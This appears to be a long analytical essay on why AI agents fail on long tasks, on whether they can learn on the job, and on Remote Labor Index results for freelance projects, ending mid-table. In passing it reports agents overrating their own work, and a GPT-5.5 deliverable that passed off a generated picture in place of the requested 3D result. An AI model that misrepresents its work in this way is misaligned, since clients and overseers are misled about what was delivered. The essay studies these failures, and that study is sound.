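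Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as an agent that becomes more dependable after the early part of a task. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that agents become more dependable. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within every task. The 50% horizon for the whole set is about 44 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, roughly one sixth as long. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the long tasks that it completes are nearly all easy ones.

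Repeated runs of the same task suggest that a good deal of the failure comes from particular tasks that an agent can't do, rather than from random slips spread evenly over a task's length. If slips were random, an agent would often fail a task once and pass it the next time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected under independence. Another analysis that Zhao cites measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon if every task had its own constant failure rate, but it was a little over two fifths.

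Zhao's own estimates show no sign that failure rates fall within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, they suggest that the rate rises or that tasks get harder for agents faster than human working time indicates. In the newer release, the result depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. All of these estimates depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. One is that an hour-long task is like the first hour of a longer one. Testing this would require the same task at several lengths.

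### A long task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues built a task whose length they could control. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure came from execution.

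With one word per turn and no chain of thought, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, an open model and the best in this part of the experiment, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the small ones could already do a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to LeCun's assumption of a constant *e*. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. When the history contained only correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Errors in the context make new errors more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. One likely cause is that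 models are trained to predict text, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) found something similar within a single answer. Models often got the last digit wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but got it right more often when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits.

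Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them worse. A chain of thought helped more. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without this training, while telling them to check their work only partly fixed the problem.

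The researchers then measured how many values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. With a chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. On LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 additions. If GPT-5 had written only one token per addition and made a fatal error in 1% of additions, its chance of success would have been about one in three billion.

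Adding up numbers is far simpler than office work, and in theory a model could do much of it in parallel. But the experiment shows that *e* depends on training, on whether the model uses a chain of thought and on what the harness leaves in the context. Sinha and colleagues describe the results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed up with the same Qwen3 model family and found that a counter stayed correct when the model wrote it out.

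### Mistakes in real runs

Agents on realistic tasks make errors in clusters too. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. They had a label for every step of the software engineering and computer use runs.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
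| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Clustering makes a run that has gone wrong much worse, but it also leaves more runs error-free than LeCun's formula would predict from the average error rate. The software engineering figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong over a long run. If errors were independent, a run of average length, 28 steps, would have a 25% chance of containing no errors. But each step in an error-free run follows a correct step, and the error rate after a correct step is 3%, so the chance is 43%.

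The rate of recovery matters even more. If agents still solve the task in 72% of the runs that contain a mistake, overall success rises from 43% to about 84%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the runs weren't a representative sample. Software agents recover well because failing tests and error messages point to the problem, even though the agents miss it in their own reasoning in 76% of cases. In computer use, agents usually notice that something is wrong but get too little feedback to fix it. Across all the runs, agents recovered from a first mistake only 30.5% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in about one run in seven.

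Much office work gives equally little feedback. If an agent posts a December invoice to January, the ledger still balances and no error message appears. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

Automatic checking is still far from catching 90% of errors. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, and the best located the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. However, a model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on labelled mistakes. When the researchers used it to choose among several attempts at each task, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This suggests that the judges' weakness comes from their training rather than the transformer architecture, since both they and the small model are transformers, as far as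 outsiders can tell.

*ReflectPO* (2026) takes a similar approach, training the agent itself on examples of recovery from errors. Before that training, the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one test of tool use and 96% on another, and often failed to repair them. Stronger models might not be better at repair. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses a hypothesis that they make fewer errors but deeper ones, which a model is especially likely to miss when reviewing its own work. The survey reports better results when something outside the model does the checking.

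### A million steps without an error

An agent can also avoid accumulating errors if the harness divides the work into tiny pieces and checks each one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes about a million moves. Each call to the model received a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, but no long history. It returned one move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

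For each move, the harness sampled several answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At one error per 1,000 answers, a run through the puzzle without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. With *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The harness also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, and completed every move correctly.

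The necessary lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the length of the task. At *k* = 3, a million moves still need more than three million answers, although a short program could solve the puzzle. Keeping the cost down also requires voting after every step. If the model is right 99% of the time on each step, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs nearly three times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on blocks of 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much, because answers for a whole block rarely match. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes on whole answers.

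Voting also requires different attempts to fail at different steps. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice, though one move in the full puzzle still took 18 rounds. METR's tasks look much less favourable, because repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail. If a model misunderstands a tax rule and gets a step right only 40% of the time, a vote with *k* = 3 lowers that to 23%.

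Some office work has the right structure. A harness could send 1,000 invoices to a model one at a time, ask for the supplier, date and amount, and compare several readings of each. Advising a client on whether to settle a lawsuit lacks that structure, because nobody can list the steps beforehand, two good answers won't match word for word, and a document that turns up late can change the whole approach. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves and leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break down this way. *LEAD* (2026) calls decomposition a prerequisite for stable execution over long tasks, but its evidence also comes from algorithmic puzzles.

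### Questions the model can't answer

Some errors come from missing knowledge rather than slips in execution. If a model's training text never mentions a private person's birthday, the model can only guess, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. More training on the same text won't help. A finite model also can't hold the answer to every possible question, so some argue that language models will inevitably make false statements. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a mathematical version of this argument, with a ceiling on how reliable any model can be at a given task, and then examines how quickly reliability falls as the output gets longer.

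In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that models inevitably state falsehoods, because a model that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one. They blame much of the problem on how tests are usually scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

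An agent has more options than a model taking a test, since it can look up the birthday or ask the client. Suppose it codes 400 transactions for the law firm with a 1% error rate. It will make four errors on average, and it has only a 2% chance of making none. If it flags the 20 entries it is least sure of, and these contain three of the four errors, an accountant can correct all but one error by checking 20 entries instead of 400. But this works only if the agent is unsure of the entries that are wrong, and the agents in Rahman and colleagues' study rarely noticed a mistake before something in their environment exposed it.

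## Can a model with a limited context and fixed weights learn a job?

An agent that lacks a fact can ask the client for it, but unless the harness saves the answer, the agent must ask again in the next session. An employee remembers, and after six months knows many things about the job that nobody wrote down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this difference, more than any lack of intelligence, is why companies get so little ordinary work out of language models.

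### Patel's argument

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, even though they are short and involve only text, and so should be ideal for a language model. A new human editor might start at the same level but would improve by noticing what the audience likes. The model begins every session with the same weights, so the user can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student longer written instructions.

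Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote them it began to make good ones. The improvement disappeared when the session ended.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would.

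Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as models do in reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and said that models were improving at both. He thought that fine-tuning, further training on a small set of specific examples, would probably fix models' poor performance on the podcast tasks. He also thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding agents back on most useful tasks.

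Patel took the argument further in a December 2025 essay, which Vasco Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if AI models could soon pick up such skills by themselves, and concluded that the companies don't expect them to. That inference is weak because, as Patel partly concedes, teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

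Patel's example of a biologist is more convincing. She has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory. Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience, but he thought learning at the human level might take another five to ten years.

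People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

### What six months of context would cost

In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the possibility that a model might not need to change its weights to learn a job. Employers often say that new employees take six months to become productive. If a model's first six months of work fitted in its context window, it could use all of that experience each time it ran.

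That would take a lot of computation, because the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Reading a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons every time attention runs. The model doesn't have to repeat them for each new token it writes, because a key-value cache stores the keys and values already computed. With the cache, the next token needs only about a million comparisons.

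The cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the text:

$$\text{bytes}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}\times\text{tokens}$$

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers per head, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would take about 330 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights. (Llama 3.1's window actually ends at about 128,000 tokens, which take up 42 GB.)

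Suppose an office worker reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, or roughly 22,000 words. Over 125 working days that comes to 3.75 million tokens, which would need a 1.2-terabyte cache. An agent that opens large spreadsheets could process far more. With ordinary attention, the hardware also has to read the entire cache for every token the model writes. Many clients can share one copy of the weights, but each client's history needs its own cache.

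These costs are high, but the architecture doesn't determine them. In Llama 3.1, 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Some newer designs use forms of attention that need less computation or memory. The provider can also save a cache and load it for the next session, so a model that uses attention doesn't have to start each session with an empty context. Vaughan (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* that OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, though its prices rise for requests of more than 272,000 tokens.

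### Finding things in a million tokens

A model with a long context window doesn't necessarily use it well. GPT-6 Astra accepts about 1.05 million tokens. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores on MRCR, a test that puts eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about the same animal.

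| Length of conversation, in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could take in a conversation of nearly a million tokens, but it was much less reliable at that length. Astra closed most of that gap. If both models are transformers, as most researchers assume, the architecture can't have caused Sol's lower reliability. In an interview that Patel quotes, Amodei offered another explanation, that performance may degrade when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it to users with long ones.

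OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure only part of what a job requires. In MRCR, the question specifies what the model should look for. Suppose a partner at the law firm writes in March that she no longer wants to charge clients for travel. In September, the agent prepares an invoice that includes a train ticket. It has to connect the ticket to her email, though nothing in the task mentions the email. Length alone can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, whose conversations were a tiny fraction of a million tokens.

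### Summaries, notes and searches

When the history no longer fits in the window, the harness has to leave something out. Many harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. OpenAI also acknowledges that each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

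Repeated compaction makes this worse, since each new summary draws on the last one. If each summary keeps 95% of the remaining details that will matter later, about 36% are left after 20 rounds. The real rate of loss isn't known, and an important detail should survive longer than a trivial one. But the agent often can't tell which details are important until much later.

Notes avoid some of this loss, because the agent can leave an old note unchanged instead of summarising it again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next. It can also search the earlier windows, including messages and tool output, so it may find a test result it never wrote down. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks.

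A searchable archive keeps everything, but the agent still has to search it at the right time. If nothing in Astra's context indicates that it already tried and rejected a fix, it has no reason to look for the record. Some harnesses search automatically and add the passages that best match the current task. But the partner's email about travel might look unlike an invoice, so the search could rank it below dozens of old invoices.

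Too much memory can also be a problem. The essay *When Memories Get Good* describes a test with an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored the note, while the open model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay reports that newer models use their notes better. It expects further improvement, especially if developers train models to do this, and expects notes and memory files to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

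### Training for tasks longer than the window

Agents can learn to work with an incomplete record. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an open model to reproduce machine-learning research papers, a task that can take 12 hours and produce far more text than fits in the model's context window. They collected thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into pieces that fitted in the window. Each piece began with the task and the paper, left out some of the earlier work, and overlapped with the piece before it. They trained the model on these pieces, then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that rose from two hours to four and then six.

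| | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| After general training | 38.6 |
| After training on the split runs | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, up to 2 hours | 57.3 |
| Up to 4 hours | 58.7 |
| Up to 6 hours | 62.6 |

PaperBench grades each attempt against a list of criteria written with the papers' authors. Training on the split runs also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the average working time from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The gain therefore combines imitation of a stronger model, much longer work, and practice at continuing from a partial history, none of which required a new architecture. The reinforcement learning stage made little difference on other kinds of task. After it, the agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and solved 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7.

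Liu and colleagues knew beforehand that the paper was the most important thing to keep, so they put it at the start of every piece. Most jobs don't offer that advantage. Nobody at the law firm could have known in March that one email about travel would matter in September. KLong can work on a single task for longer, but its weights don't change after training, so it doesn't learn from one paper to the next.

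### Changing the weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all forms of learning on the job with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1},s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,s_n,e_n)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is what the harness has stored, *e* is the new experience and *U* is the procedure for learning from it. Summaries and notes change only *s*. Periodic retraining changes θ, so the model could apply a lesson without having to find a note about it.

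The main danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, which researchers described in 1989. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training it on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists three common remedies: mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and adding new weights for new skills. Google's Nested Learning instead updates different parts of the network at different speeds.

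Retraining can also lose information because the model learns nothing between training runs, and a fact that appears once in six months of records may leave hardly any trace in the weights. Notes are much better for keeping an unusual account number.

Developers also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that people trust a model partly because it works the same today as it did yesterday, and a model that learned continuously could behave differently for each user. The developer would have to keep retesting such a model. A developer that served several law firms with the same retrained weights would also have to keep one firm's secrets from reaching another.

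Retraining is still possible. A forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027* replied to Patel's 2025 post that developers could fine-tune models on data from real work, at first every week and later every day. He gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. He based this on the expectation that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so his estimate depends on more than progress in fine-tuning.

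### Do agents get better with experience?

A test of learning needs to compare the same agent with and without past experience. Otherwise a strong model that learns nothing can look better than a weak one that learns a lot. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on six kinds of task, including sales forecasting, software engineering and poker.

In one of them, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is no longer true.

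Asawa and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

The two averages are the agent's scores with and without past experience, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

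| Model | How it kept its experience | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic compaction | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with automatic compaction | 14.6% |
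| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched it on gain. Most of the figures are also uncertain by three to nine percentage points.

The gains behind this average varied widely by task. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting and 44% on the database. On the disease studies, agents learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidental patterns in the data misled them. Some agents also repeated early mistakes after feedback had shown they were wrong. Even agents with the full history in context relied too heavily on the latest cases, so a bigger context window wouldn't fix that problem.

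These results are a poor guide to what current agents could learn in six months. The models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and each sequence contains only tens of tasks, so keeping the full history is much easier than it would be in a real job. A gain of 100% would mean a perfect score, which a person might not reach either, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that agents learn a quarter as well as people.

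*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 roles. In one sequence, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes to the old version, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier findings along the way. Assignments have about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all the criteria for one assignment to move on to the next. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep notes and skills from one sequence to another.

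The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences, even though it could revise failed work once after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2% of the assignments. The feedback and second attempt typically added about five percentage points across the systems tested.

Those scores measure competence at linked assignments more than learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 24% of the sequences and pass 46% of the assignments, which is very close to Opus 5's result. But later assignments are harder by design, so an agent with a steady pass rate could still be learning a good deal. Measuring that learning would require erasing the agent's notes before some assignments and seeing how much worse it did.

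The same question applies to business simulations. The agent in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* might keep its simulated company solvent because it has learned from its notes how that company works, or because it was already good at finance. Running it again with an empty notepad each month would show how much its performance depends on experience.

### Are context and notes enough?

The case for relying on context and notes has become stronger since Patel's first essay. Astra's long-context scores are far above its predecessor's, and agents have made large gains from experience on at least some business tasks. Patel takes the case seriously but still thinks a model has to store what it learns in its weights. He says a cache can't keep growing as the model learns from more users. He also considers it wasteful that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users while the model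 learns nothing from them.

Both points matter more to a developer that wants one model to learn from everybody than to a law firm that needs an agent to know one set of books. He also argues, and this applies to the law firm too, that people compress their experience when they learn, which seems to help them generalise. An experienced bookkeeper can sense which invoices look wrong without recalling every earlier one. The agents that picked up coincidental patterns from the disease data did so despite having plenty of recorded experience. Better training might correct that without any change to the weights on the job.

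How well such a model can learn a job probably depends largely on how much of the job people can put into words. Bookkeeping for the law firm should suit an agent with notes. A newcomer mostly has to learn rules and facts, such as which costs a certain client refuses to pay, and an agent can read a file of these in seconds. Rules for recognising a macrophage on one laboratory's slides are harder to write, though the agent could keep labelled pictures in its context. Video editing is in between. Patel could write down that he dislikes long introductions, but he might not be able to explain why one cut is funnier than another.

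Video editing would therefore be a good test. Patel could hire a human editor and start an agent on the same day, give both the same corrections for six months, and record how often he accepted each one's work without changes. He would also need a second copy of the agent whose notes he erased every month, and a third that a developer fine-tuned on his corrections. Recording where experience makes a difference would also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) does this for machine-learning research by measuring how experience affects an agent's starting point, exploration and final result.

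If the agent with notes improved as fast as the human editor, it wouldn't need to update its weights to learn that job. If it stopped improving while the fine-tuned copy continued, fixed weights would be the obstacle, but developers could let the weights change without replacing the transformer. If both versions stopped improving while the human kept getting better, that would be stronger evidence that the transformer itself is the limit. Poor training could still be the cause, so a fair test would compare them with a different architecture trained equally well.

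## How much paid remote work can AI agents complete to a client's standard?

Much freelance work doesn't require six months of learning on the job, so an agent that can't learn that way could still do it. A new client sends a brief and some files, the freelancer delivers the result a few days later, and they may never work together again.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on paid remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% by the middle of 2026. A model older than the mid-2026 leader had already scored 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. Both tests compare agents' work with professionals' work, so the size of the gap between their scores needs explaining.

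### 240 finished jobs

Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and advertised in the other 43. They bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers for an average of $41 each. These freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform. Of the samples, 207 passed several rounds of checking. The researchers commissioned the other 33 of the 240 projects or found them online, and got times and prices from the people who made them.

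Every project has a brief, input files and the deliverable the professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three examples. One client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. A tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. Another client sends a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and wants a clean plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

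The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5), and the largest took more than 100. The average price was $633 (median $200). The freelancers reported these figures themselves, but Brand and Burnham consider the times fairly realistic because they correlate well with the prices.

The researchers left out work that they couldn't evaluate from a self-contained set of files. They excluded photography on location because it is physical, search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because it is hard to evaluate in a web viewer. They also excluded tutoring, which requires contact with the client, and project management, which requires a team. The final set covers 23 categories and leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Some of the excluded work, such as back-end programming, probably suits agents better than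 what remains, while work that involves dealing with clients may suit them less. An RLI score could therefore overstate or understate how much freelance work in general agents can complete.

### How evaluators decide

For each project, three evaluators independently read the brief, look through the input files and compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's. Each judges the agent's work to be worse (a reasonable client would reject it), equally good (the client would accept it) or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work equally good or better.

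Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average. That is long enough to notice a missing video but perhaps not a wrong measurement in a floor plan, so they may have accepted some work that would disappoint a real client. They also knew which deliverable was the freelancer's, because it served as their reference, so an evaluator who dislikes AI-generated work could have judged the agent's work too harshly.

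Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly all the work is bad, evaluators can agree that often by rejecting nearly all of it. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently people judge borderline work, which matters more as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

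### From 6 projects to 38

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, gives the automation rates below. The numbers of projects are calculated from these percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
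| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

(Scale Labs describes the scored set as the 230 projects it keeps private, but the percentages only give whole numbers of projects if all 240 count.)

The Center for AI Safety first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this score covered 218 of the 240 projects, so evaluators had accepted 35. The final score of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 passed three of the other 22. The leaderboard has no scores for newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the best available agent may well do better.

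The first agents completed so few projects that their ranking means little. Manus, a commercial agent, ranked first with only four more completed projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked last. The rise in scores since then is too large to be chance. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error around Fable 5's score would run from about 12% to 21%, well above the first agents' scores.

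The share of projects that an agent completes can also differ from the share of money those projects are worth. Manus completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total, but they were cheaper than average. They were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that all the projects cost.

### Broken files and crude drawings

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations of the first agents. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. Files were corrupt or in an unusable format in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Many deliverables had more than one fault.

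The failures included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, childlike drawings made of simple shapes, and web games that worked but looked amateurish. The language model didn't cause every failure. The command-line harness strongly encouraged agents to use separate models for images, speech and video. Brand and Burnham point out that an agent that uses the video generator Veo 3 also gets its weaknesses, such as inaccurate text on screen.

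Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking requires looking at the result and interacting with it. Rahman and colleagues' agents similarly recovered from mistakes much less often when using a graphical interface than when writing software. The first agents still succeeded at some RLI projects, including creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the music, designing logos, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

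The failures in the Center for AI Safety's 2026 examples are less obvious. Fable 5's ring looks much better than the other agents' rings, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of the bathroom it delivered, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A client would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 deliverables shown.

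### A better model or a better setup?

The researchers changed the agents' working conditions a great deal between the first round and the 2026 round.

| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Harness | Scale AI's computer-use harness, or OpenHands on the command line | Claude Code or Codex, with computer use added |
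| Software | Little that suited the projects | More than 30 professional applications |
| Review before delivery | None added | A critic agent |

The early scores probably understated what the models could do, because an agent with one hour and no suitable 3D software will fail at architecture however capable its model is. First-round results also differed by interface. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects using the command line and 0.8% using the graphical desktop, although a person would find most of this work much easier on a desktop.

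The Center for AI Safety didn't rerun the older models under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the increase came from better models. The researchers told Brand and Burnham that agents already had much more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested. It still completed only nine projects, so more time and software were not enough for that model. In the mid-2026 round, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same tools, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. It had three times the budget, but its tokens also cost more, and the researchers set both budgets so that agents would seldom reach them. The rise from 20 projects to 38 therefore came mostly from the change of model, while the earlier rise from 10 to 20 could have come largely from the setup.

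One of the changes was to add a separate critic agent, because the researchers had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and seldom examined it critically. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises its deliverable until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves results and makes extra spending more useful, but doesn't say by how much.

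No person takes part in the loop, so the agent still works without human help. The loop changes only the harness, as voting did in Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle. Unlike voting, a critic can help improve work such as an animation, where there are no matching answers to count. But the critic has to recognise bad work, and it did not stop GPT-5.5's substitute bathroom picture from reaching the evaluators.

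### An AI judge accepts too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, which opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. They then used the judge on two models that hadn't been used to set the threshold.

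| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
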